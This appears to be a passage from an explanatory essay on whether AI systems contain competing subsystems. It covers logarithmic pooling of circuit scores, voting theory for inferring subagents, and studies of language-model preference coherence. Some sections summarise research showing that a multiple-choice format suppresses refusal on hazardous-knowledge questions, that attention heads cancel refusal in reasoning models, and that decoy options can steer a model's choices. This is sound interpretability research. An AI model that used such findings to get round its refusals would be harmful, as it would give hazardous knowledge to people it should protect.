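Most language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that produces text one word at a time. (Strictly, it produces tokens, which can be parts of words.) For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to that list. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, write this as

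xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ,

where xˡ is the list after layer l. The term aˡ comes from the layer's *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and mˡ comes from a block that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score is therefore, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of what each component contributed to it. The model then raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the probabilities of the possible next words.

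A *circuit* is a group of components that do a particular job together. One circuit that adds 5 to a word's score outweighs four that each subtract 1, so circuits don't combine like voters with one vote each.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Suppose a model has to continue the text "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One circuit retrieves "Apple", the fact learned in training, and another copies "Google" from the text. Both circuits allow "a" as the next word, since the sentence could continue "a team of engineers".

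| | Apple | Google | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory circuit's scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Copying circuit's scores | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Probabilities from memory alone | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.260 |
| Probabilities from copying alone | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.260 |
| Probabilities from the total | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

We can also calculate the last row without the scores. Multiplying the two circuits' probabilities for each word gives 0.025, 0.025 and 0.067, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. This works because e raised to a sum equals the product of e raised to each term. Raising each distribution to a weight, multiplying the results and rescaling them is called *logarithmic pooling*. Here both weights are 1.

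If each circuit voted for the word it scores highest, Apple and Google would tie. If the model averaged the two distributions, "a" would be the least likely word, at 0.260. Logarithmic pooling makes "a" the most likely, because neither circuit gives it a very low score. A very low score from one circuit can nearly rule a word out.

As with the modules that added Q-values, a circuit's influence depends on the scale of its scores. In a language model, training sets these scales.

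Each possible next word gets a single total, like the rover's summed scores, so the model's ranking of these words can't contain a cycle at any single step.

### When one part's influence depends on another

The contributions are not independent, because later components read the list that earlier ones have added to. The model also rescales the list to a standard size at several points. If one component adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first component's contribution to 0.6. Without the second component, it would have been 1.

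Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, measured how much such dependence matters. They gave a small model, Gemma 2B, false statements about capital cities and switched off attention heads to see whether the model would give the true capital or the one in the text. They picked out the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the text was one false sentence. When the text was a persuasive false paragraph, removing two of those heads instead lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13.

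The effect of switching off several heads wasn't the sum of their separate effects either. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much switching off each one helped the model give the true answer. With a persuasive paragraph, the probability of that answer was 0.03 before any heads were switched off. It rose to 0.12 with the top-ranked head off and 0.24 with the top three off, but fell to 0.14 with the top ten off. They got better results by running the model twice. The first run recorded what the chosen heads normally contributed, and the second added scaled copies of those recordings, so that changes to early heads couldn't distort the signals from later ones.

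A transformer is therefore a weighted sum whose weights depend on the text. Its preferences cannot form a cycle within a single step, but they could across prompts. Asking a model to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A involves three different texts, and the circuits may have different weights in each. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether models actually choose in cycles.

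### Memory against the text in view

In 2024, Francesco Ortu and colleagues used sentences like the iPhone example to study how two mechanisms compete for one output. They put the word "Redefine" before a false statement, repeated the statement without its last word, and recorded whether the model completed it with the true word or the false one. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, a few heads seemed to determine the result.

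Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,098 prompts. GPT-2 gave the true word about 5 per cent of the time. When they multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by five, the rate rose to 46 per cent. Two heads out of 144 would rarely have so much effect if all heads had equal weight, like voters.

The result was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model. Changing its most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Its heads may be less specialised, or the method may have missed the important ones. The prompt's wording mattered as much as the heads did. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of a repeated sentence, GPT-2 gave the true answer half the time with no changes to its heads.

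The two GPT-2 heads suppress copying, whether or not the copied word is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false statements with true ones and multiplying the heads' attention by ten. The share of true answers fell below 70 per cent. Heads that favoured the truth should not have lowered it. In Pythia 6.9B, another language model, some heads supported the true word on certain topics and the false word on others.

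Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for something that selects between the two mechanisms. They built 7,642 examples in which a false answer appeared either in an irrelevant sentence or in a plausible claim about the subject. They then averaged the difference between a model's internal states in the two cases to get a direction they could add to the running sum or subtract from it.

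Adding 30 times this direction made Gemma 2 2B ignore a misleading text and recall the true answer in up to 66 per cent of cases on one set of questions, compared with almost none before. Subtracting three times the direction made it copy from a vague text it would otherwise have ignored, in up to 34 per cent of cases. The effects were smaller in a model half the size. Farahani and colleagues concluded that copying is easier to induce than recall, because it takes a smaller multiple of the direction and works at more places in the text. But the smaller multiple also succeeded less often, so "easier" refers to the size of the change needed.

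A single direction that switches a model between two sources of information is more like the simulated rabbit's arbitrator, which chose which module to follow, than like a vote. But the strength of each source still matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when memory and text conflict, the odds that a model follows the text fall by 31 to 40 per cent with each unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity.

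### Refusal against compliance

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and this tendency can also compete with others. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 test questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer them as open questions, but almost never refused when it had to pick A, B, C or D.

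The researchers identified the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters and switched them off. On questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended, the average probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the average probability of a word that begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

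Some of that rise was inevitable, because probabilities must add up to 1. But if all the other words had gained in proportion, the refusal word would have reached only about 0.012. The rest of the rise suggests that the letter-promoting heads were suppressing refusal. The model still usually chose a letter, and the effect was weaker in a second model, Qwen3 8B.

In these tests, the multiple-choice format mostly kept the push towards refusal from forming, so refusal was not simply outvoted. Earlier research had found a direction in models' internal states associated with refusing. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment with that direction, Llama's internal state scored about 0.11 for the open questions it usually refused and 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions.

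In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in poorly trained models that reason at length before answering. In these models, a push towards refusal formed, but other components cancelled it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. The estimated chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. A small set of attention heads pushed against refusal at that point, and switching off 3 per cent of them cut the share of harmful answers to below 10 per cent.

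Yin and colleagues warn that when researchers remove one component in such tests, others may partly make up for it. A head that seems unimportant when removed may therefore have contributed a lot.

It is also hard to tell where one subsystem ends and another begins. A model may refuse because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer, and these refusals could come from two subsystems, one for safety and one for honesty. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In six models, the internal directions for the two kinds had an alignment of 0.70 to 0.79 where they were most similar, and the differences between them became clearer in later layers. The decision to refuse seems to form before the reason for it, which doesn't fit the idea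 of two separate voters.

### A theory of agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) examines when the parts of a neural network would benefit from being combined. It models each part as an agent, represented by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes. The paper defines the agent's utility for outcome o as log Pᵢ(o), so the agent prefers outcomes that are more probable under Pᵢ. Language models learn to maximise the same quantity when they are trained to predict text.

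If the combined distribution is P, agent i gains from joining when its average utility is higher under P than under its own distribution:

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both gain. Suppose one gives the road a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives about 0.79. Both agents favour the road, so the first gains from the rise to 0.79 and the second loses from the fall. If they had different favourites, both would lose.

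Averaging the agents' distributions is equivalent to picking one agent at random and letting it decide. This can't benefit every agent either, however many outcomes there are, because the weighted total of their gains is negative unless their distributions are identical.

Logarithmic pooling can make every agent better off when there are three or more outcomes. Lee and colleagues prove this with a construction that applies to the rover's routes, where two modules usually favour the road but each sometimes favours a different detour.

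| | Road | Shore | Ravine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Second module | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Pooled, with weights of ½ | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each module almost rules out the other's detour, so the pool mostly takes the road. Each module's average utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20. But the memory and copying circuits in the iPhone example would both lose under equal weights, with average utility falling from −0.71 to −1.62. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of agents, no positive weights let every agent gain.

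### Does probability stand for preference?

These results depend on reading probabilities as preferences, which has odd consequences. The first module gives the shore a probability of 0.1, yet it counts as better off when the shore's probability falls almost to zero. It would score higher still, at −0.11, if the rover always took the road. By this measure, the module would gain by always acting on its most probable option, without combining with another module. The benefit in the example comes from making the choice less random, and cooperation is only one way to do that.

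A prediction also needn't express a wish. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 in a weather report isn't trying to make it rain. The reading is more plausible for a model that developers have gone on to train with rewards. In the standard theory of such training, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/β),

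where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is itself a kind of logarithmic pooling, in which one factor reflects prediction and the other reflects what the developers rewarded. Someone who saw only the final probabilities couldn't separate the two.

The theory also doesn't identify a network's real parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different agents whose distributions pool to it. As with Wentworth's committees, being able to describe a network as a set of subagents doesn't show that the network contains them. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that their components need not match any circuit or personality that a researcher could find.

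The same caution applies to its best-known result, about the *Waluigi effect*, a reported tendency for models trained to be helpful to become easier to push into the opposite behaviour. It is named after the rival of the Nintendo hero Luigi. Suppose a model is a pool of a helpful part (Luigi), an equally strong opposite (Waluigi) and a neutral part. Training raises Luigi's weight by 0.10, which on its own would shift the model's behaviour by 0.10 units. If the behaviour may shift by only 0.04, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.06 and the neutral part's must fall by at least 0.16.

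The conclusion follows from the requirement that the model as a whole barely changes. Developers often penalise large changes during training, but training could meet that limit by raising Luigi's weight less, or by reducing the weight of other helpful parts. The theorem assumes that neither happens. It describes one way the effect could arise, but provides no evidence that it arises this way in real models.

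Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small total change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This result is also about distributions, and the paper doesn't test it on a trained model.

### Are the parts agents?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the field needs a mathematical theory of *hierarchical agency*, in which agents are made of other agents, as a state is made of citizens. Kulveit suggests that one part of an AI system might track helpfulness and another harmlessness, and that the whole could change as these parts interact, particularly if the system helps prepare its own training data. A good theory would describe the whole and the parts with the same kind of mathematical object, and let them hold different beliefs and have goals about each other. The distributions in Lee and colleagues'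 theory meet the first requirement.

One reader replied that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader expected the model to fit early AI systems with human-level abilities just as poorly. Their components would have different abilities and tendencies, but calling them agents would not help much. Another reader suggested treating agency as a matter of degree, since crowds and companies already seem less like agents than people do.

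Kulveit's test, borrowed from Dennett, is whether treating something as an agent helps predict its behavior. Single attention heads do badly on this test. "This head wants the truth" gave the wrong prediction when the text was true, while "this head suppresses copying" gave the right one whether the text was true or false. The heads that Li and colleagues studied switched which answer they promoted when the text became more persuasive.

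Broader tendencies do somewhat better, because knowing that a model leans towards refusing dangerous requests lets us predict its answers to many differently worded questions. But we would expect an agent that preferred refusal to pursue it in more than one way, and in Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, changing the format was enough to keep the tendency from forming. Refusal is therefore a subsystem in the sense used so far, but it is far from the self-preserving subagents that Ngo's coalitional agency assumes.

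## Can the subsystems be inferred from behaviour?

Researchers can look inside a language model and switch off its attention heads, but often an observer can see only which options an agent had and which one it chose. It is hard to infer from these choices what the subsystems prefer and what rule aggregates their preferences, because agents with very different subsystems or aggregation rules can make exactly the same choices.

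### A committee for every pattern

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cyclic ones, even if every voter has a complete and transitive ranking. The construction uses two voters for each pair of options. If the pattern puts a above b, one voter ranks a first, b second, then the remaining options. The other ranks the remaining options first, in reverse order, then a, then b. Both voters prefer a to b, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out.

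Suppose an observer sees the rover choose the road over the shore, the shore over the ravine, and the ravine over the road. The construction gives six voters.

| Choice to explain | First voter's ranking | Second voter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| road over shore | road, shore, ravine | ravine, road, shore |
| shore over ravine | shore, ravine, road | road, shore, ravine |
| ravine over road | ravine, road, shore | shore, ravine, road |

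The observer has correctly inferred the preference rankings of the caution, curiosity and speed modules, but has listed each ranking twice and so counted six modules instead of three.

The method does much worse with a second rover that has only one module, which ranks the road first, the shore second and the ravine third. This rover chooses the road over the ravine, so the voters in the last row become "road, ravine, shore" and "shore, road, ravine". The six voters now produce all the rover's choices, each by four votes to two. An observer who believed the rover contained this committee would wrongly conclude that it was in constant internal conflict.

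Assuming that the agent uses a different voting rule doesn't necessarily help us infer its subsystems. In *Social Indeterminacy*, Kalai (2004) extended McGarvey's theorem to a broad class of rules in which no individual has much voting power.

### How many rankings explain an agent's choices?

McGarvey's theorem covers choices between two options. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers menus of any size. It explains an agent's choices with a set of rankings, where each choice must be the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking. In one example, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak if the menu also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

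For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. Suppose the agent doesn't choose option b when all N are available. For each other option, include a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent picks b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and a ranking with a missing option first explains the choice.

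Suppose the rover with three modules takes the road when all three routes are available. Using the shore as b gives the rankings "road, shore, ravine" and "ravine, shore, road". These two rankings together explain this choice and all three choices in the cycle. But the rover has three modules, and none of them has the second ranking.

Finding that a few rankings explain an agent's choices is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues proved that almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings when the number of options, N, is large. If an agent chose from every possible menu drawn from 30 options, two rankings would be very unlikely to explain all its choices by chance.

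Even then, the agent might not have two parts. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine needs only one ranking, by price, and a rule for using it. Yet explaining the diner's choices from a list of 16 wines in this way takes four rankings. The number of rankings, like the smallest number of members in a vetoing committee, describes the choices and not the mechanism behind them.

An agent with two motives can also look as if it has only one. Suppose a rover takes the most interesting route if any route is interesting enough, and otherwise takes the fastest. All its choices fit a single ranking, which lists the routes that are interesting enough in order of interest, then the others in order of speed.

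### What a theory of subagents has to fix in advance

The economists Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman treat a choice as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time, each with its own strength. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007), they accept that several sets of preferences may explain the same choices, so they describe all the sets that do.

Green and Hojman's later paper, *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (2015), shows how little such a theory rules out. It considers rules under which an option that the agent already chooses stays chosen if it rises in some of the underlying preferences. Under almost every such rule, every possible pattern of choices can result from some mixture of preferences. Green and Hojman conclude that their model "cannot be rejected using choice data alone".

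Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that such a model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even when the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. An earlier version of the paper estimated that, under an extra assumption about scale, an explanation generally needs at most five selves for each "mistake", which is roughly a departure from what a single ranking would allow.

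Saying that an agent "has subagents" therefore doesn't explain its behaviour, because some other set of subagents would have fitted the opposite behaviour equally well. By contrast, saying that it has one fixed ranking of the options rules out most patterns of choice. A theory of subagents can also rule out some patterns if it specifies the number of parts, the rule or the structure before the choices are observed.

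Green and Hojman show that an agent with only two preferences and three options can't make cyclic choices, because the stronger preference wins any disagreement over a pair. When all three options are available, the agent also can't choose the one that loses to both of the others in pairs. But it can still compromise. Suppose someone dividing a dollar can keep 100, 75 or 50 cents, and gives selfishness a weight of 0.6 and fairness a weight of 0.4. In each pair, this person keeps the larger amount. Suppose also that, with all three options available, an option gets a preference's full weight for ranking first, 0.8 of that weight for ranking second, and nothing for ranking last. The person then keeps 75 cents, which scores 0.8, against 0.6 for keeping everything and 0.4 for an equal split.

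An observer who knows the number of voters can sometimes work out all their rankings from the agent's choices. If the observer knows that the rover has exactly three modules with equal votes and no ties, its cycle reveals all three rankings. Each of the three choices in the cycle needs at least two supporters, so the modules must cast at least six supporting votes in total. No ranking can agree with more than two of the choices, so each module must support exactly two, and each must oppose a different choice. Only the rankings of caution, curiosity and speed meet this condition. With five modules, several combinations of rankings would produce the same cycle.

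Knowing the number of voters often provides a weaker test than this example suggests. Two voters with equal votes can never produce a majority cycle, as Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) note in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. But three voters can produce every pattern of majorities on up to seven options, so an observer would need to study at least eight options before any pairwise choices could count against a three-module theory. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, report that three voters can't produce 96 of the 6,880 patterns on eight options, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to 12 options, and the smallest number of options with a pattern they can't produce is between 13 and 22.

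With enough options, a committee of any fixed size cannot produce most patterns, but checking a particular pattern can be hard. *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether k voters could have produced a given pattern is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For one pattern with 23 options, an earlier program ran for six weeks without finding an answer. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's search took 22 hours on a laptop to show that five voters couldn't produce it.

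### One test for four structures

An observer can learn more by controlling which option the agent currently has. Suppose the observer sets one of the three routes as the rover's current plan, offers another, and records which one the rover chooses. The table shows the results if the modules have their original rankings and consider only the current offer. In the fifth column, curiosity decides whether to put an offer to a majority vote. The last column uses the earlier total scores of 17 for the road, 16 for the shore and 15 for the ravine.

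| Current plan | Offer | Majority vote | Veto for each module | Curiosity sets the agenda | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | shore | road | road | road | road |
| shore | road | road | shore | shore | road |
| shore | ravine | shore | shore | shore | shore |
| ravine | shore | shore | ravine | shore | shore |
| ravine | road | ravine | ravine | ravine | road |
| road | ravine | ravine | road | ravine | road |

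Someone who knew the modules' rankings and scores could identify the structure from the second and last rows alone. Majority voting gives the road and then the ravine, while vetoes give the shore and then the road. Letting curiosity set the agenda gives the shore and then the ravine. The weighted sum gives the road both times.

Without that knowledge, the observer has to look for patterns that don't depend on particular rankings. If there are no ties, changing the default doesn't change the result of a weighted sum or of a majority vote among an odd number of modules. A cycle would rule out a sum with fixed weights, but the absence of one wouldn't rule out majority voting.

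The default does matter with vetoes, and also when curiosity sets the agenda. Neither structure lets a series of swaps lead back to the starting point. But the agenda-setting rover will swap the road for the ravine, and the ravine for the shore, while refusing to swap the road directly for the shore. A rover with vetoes could never do this, because if no module objected to either of the first two swaps, none would object to the direct swap.

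The observer can also change how highly one module scores an option. Suppose engineers clear part of the ravine, raising the speed module's score for it from 10 to 20 without affecting the other modules' scores. The ravine's total rises to 25, so the weighted sum now ranks the ravine above the road. The other three columns stay the same because the speed module already ranked the ravine first.

This test also distinguishes a veto from another possible explanation for the veto column. A rover that added up scores but changed plans only for a gain of more than two points would keep every default in the table, just as if each module had a veto. Clearing the ravine would make that rover leave the road for a gain of eight points, whereas Caution's veto would still block the move.

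All these comparisons assume that the modules' preferences and the rule stay the same throughout the test. This is reasonable for a simple rover with fixed software, but less so for a language model whose circuits vary in influence from prompt to prompt.

### Menus, missing parts and response times

Adding an option to a menu can reveal preferences that pairwise choices do not. In *Self Control and Behavioral Choices*, Borah and Garg (2021) model a person whose "should-self" eliminates the worst options and whose "want-self" picks the best of what remains. Specifying this structure lets them work out how far choices reveal each self's ranking.

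Suppose the rover's caution module eliminates the riskiest route whenever there are three, and its speed module then picks the fastest one left. When there are only two routes, the speed module picks the faster one. The rover chooses the ravine over the road, but switches to the road when the shore is also available. An observer who knew the structure could infer that the speed module ranks the ravine above the road and that the caution module ranks the ravine as the riskiest of the three. Without knowing the structure, the observer might conclude only that the choices don't fit a single ranking.

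Disabling a module provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose the observer switches off curiosity while the rover plans to go to the shore, then offers it the road. Caution and speed both prefer the road, so the rover will switch under majority voting, vetoes or a weighted sum. But if only curiosity can put offers to a vote, there will be no vote and the rover will keep its plan. This test is less reliable in a neural network because other components may partly compensate for the disabled one.

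Response times might reveal disagreement that isn't visible in the final choice. If modules exchange proposals until they agree, a unanimous decision should take less time than one that requires bargaining. However, an agent with a single utility function may also take longer when two options are almost equally good, and a program may spend the same time on every decision. Slow choices are therefore weak evidence of subagents unless the observer knows something about how the agent computes its choices.

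### Using only the consistent choices

An observer may be able to rank an agent's options without identifying its subsystems. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. This must hold across different menus and "ancillary conditions", such as the default, the order of presentation and the time of the choice. If the agent sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the pair stays unranked.

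This relation can't contain a cycle if the agent chooses something from every finite menu. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. The agent would have to choose one option from a menu of all three, but each is an option it never chooses when the one ranked above it is available.

In the earlier example, the rover's choices between pairs of routes form a cycle, but it takes the road when all three are available. It never chooses the shore when the road is available, or the ravine when the shore is available. Bernheim and Rangel's relation therefore ranks the road above the shore and the shore above the ravine. It leaves the road and the ravine unranked, because the rover chooses the ravine from that pair but the road from all three.

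An observer can sometimes use the same relation to find what an agent's selves agree on. Suppose each ancillary condition brings out a self with its own utility function, and every menu can occur under every condition. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation then ranks x above y exactly when all the selves prefer x to y. The observer does not have to show first that the selves exist.

Green and Hojman instead look for agreement among the preferences inferred from the choices. Bernheim and Rangel object that this method doesn't generally match the standard analysis, even when the agent is rational. This mismatch occurs for the rover with one module. Its choices fit a consistent ranking, but the six voters that McGarvey's construction gives it don't agree unanimously about any pair of routes. Bernheim and Rangel's relation recovers the whole ranking.

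Bernheim and Rangel's method requires someone to decide which choices should count. If a person plans to work tomorrow but then plays instead, the choices alone don't show whether the plan or the later decision is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, but want an explicit reason. Without one, they leave the conflict unresolved.

The relation can also become less useful as evidence accumulates, because testing the agent under new conditions can remove a ranking between two options but can't restore one that an earlier choice has ruled out. For a rover with vetoes that keeps every default in the table, no two routes would be ranked. If an agent chooses partly at random, a single stray choice can leave a pair unranked. A language model that samples its answers may eventually choose almost any option, so an observer would have to study how often it makes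 each choice, for example by fitting a mixture of preference rankings to its answers.

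## Do language models choose as if they had one set of preferences?

A researcher can give a language model the same choice thousands of times and record how often it picks each option. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using pairs drawn from 510 outcomes on subjects from personal finances to global politics. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. It gives each outcome a fixed score, adds random noise to both scores in each comparison, and selects the outcome with the higher total.

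Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of scores fitted the choices of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that models develop coherent values as they get larger. If so, one utility function could predict a large model's choices, however many circuits compete inside the model. Several papers tested this claim in 2026, and their results conflict.

### How well one ranking predicts the choices

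Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. The outcomes were political policies and saving the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, or of animals of different species. For each model and topic, they fitted scores to some of the model's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate on average and at least 88.9 per cent accurate in every case.

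Even so, the choices can form cycles. If a ranking mispredicts each choice with probability q, independently of the others, the choices among any three outcomes form a cycle with probability q(1 − q). An error rate of 5.6 per cent would produce cycles in about 5 per cent of triples, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. In practice, the errors probably cluster among outcomes that the model rates almost equally.

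Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for cycles directly. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, they checked whether it also preferred a to c. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, always did, and seven others did at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 85.7 per cent, so one in seven of its chains formed a cycle. Choosing at random between a and c would give a score of 50 per cent.

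The task makes consistency fairly easy, because each portfolio has only two numbers. Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula that rewards return μ and penalises risk σ:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

For the seven models with readable internal scores, this formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly each model preferred one portfolio to another. Like the rover's weighted sum, a fixed formula of this kind can't produce a cycle. The risk-aversion parameter β was positive for all twelve models but differed among them by a factor of almost four.

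The same models were much less consistent about things that shouldn't matter. When the two portfolios were identical, some models put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster removed this *position bias* before testing for cycles by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The change ranged from about 17 per cent in one model to fifteenfold in another. These figures correspond to scores of 0.92 and 0.12 on an index of 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds change and a score of 1 means no change. Such a shift will seldom reverse a strong preference, but it can decide a close one. Someone who controls the options could therefore steer a model by adding one that it would never choose.

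### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether their rankings affect anything besides choices between two outcomes. They asked the same seven models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that couldn't see the promise then judged which entry was better.

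Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models were capable of writing better. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without that encouragement. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

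Consequences sometimes mattered too. Entries that would have funded something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no promise attached. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training may have affected the writing directly, without the models comparing outcomes.

A ranking can be real without affecting how hard someone works. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and work equally well for both, and a model may not believe that the sponsor exists. Still, if a model were pursuing the outcomes it ranks highest, we would expect it to use an easy opportunity to bring them about. An observer who knew only the ranking would have predicted wrongly here.

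### Better options that win less often

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had measured extend to new cases. They took some of the same outcomes and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from a deep recession to a mild one. They kept 100 ladders after checking that another model could recover the intended order.

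They then compared every rung with 30 outcomes from outside the ladder. A model that prefers each rung to the one below should choose the higher rung over a given outside outcome at least as often as it chooses the lower one. Otherwise it may prefer an improved rung A⁺ to A, A to an outside outcome B, and B to A⁺, which is a cycle.

When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 91 to 99 per cent of the time. They were far less consistent when they compared a rung with an option from outside the ladder. The table shows the percentage of seven-rung sequences in which the win rate never fell from one rung to the next, for the six models tested both with and without time to reason before answering.

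| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one in both columns, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped five of the six models, the smallest one most, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

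This measure is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A single small dip fails a sequence, even though each win rate comes from only 20 answers. But a model that always picks the outside rival passes automatically, because its win rate never moves. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1 per cent of sequences, but only 58.0 per cent showed a statistically significant rise, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a rival may be better than every rung, but such sequences provide little evidence of coherent values.

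Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics. With reasoning, the models averaged 89 per cent on life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models inherit disagreements from their training text. The first average covers only four ladders and the second only three, so this suggestion needs more evidence.

### Can one noisy ranking explain the reversals?

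A model with a single ranking can still reverse a choice occasionally if its answers are partly random. To see how much noise can explain, suppose a model chooses the road over the shore 70 per cent of the time and the shore over the ravine 80 per cent. If every outcome has a fixed score and every comparison adds the same kind of noise, the road must score higher than the shore, so its lead over the ravine is larger than the shore's. The model should therefore choose the road over the ravine at least 80 per cent of the time.

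This condition, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z) whenever both are at least ½. If the model chose the road over the ravine only 60 per cent of the time, it would fall 20 percentage points short, even though its most likely choices contain no cycle. A ladder on which the win rate falls also violates the condition if the model prefers the higher rung.

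Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured these shortfalls in seven models with publicly available weights. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four different wordings.

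They then worked out how large the shortfalls would be if each model had a single ranking. They scored each item by its average win rate against the other 49, then fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' scores into a win probability, requiring only that the curve never slope downwards. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many answers per pair as the real data. This simulation was their *null model*, the pattern they would expect if noise alone explained the shortfalls.

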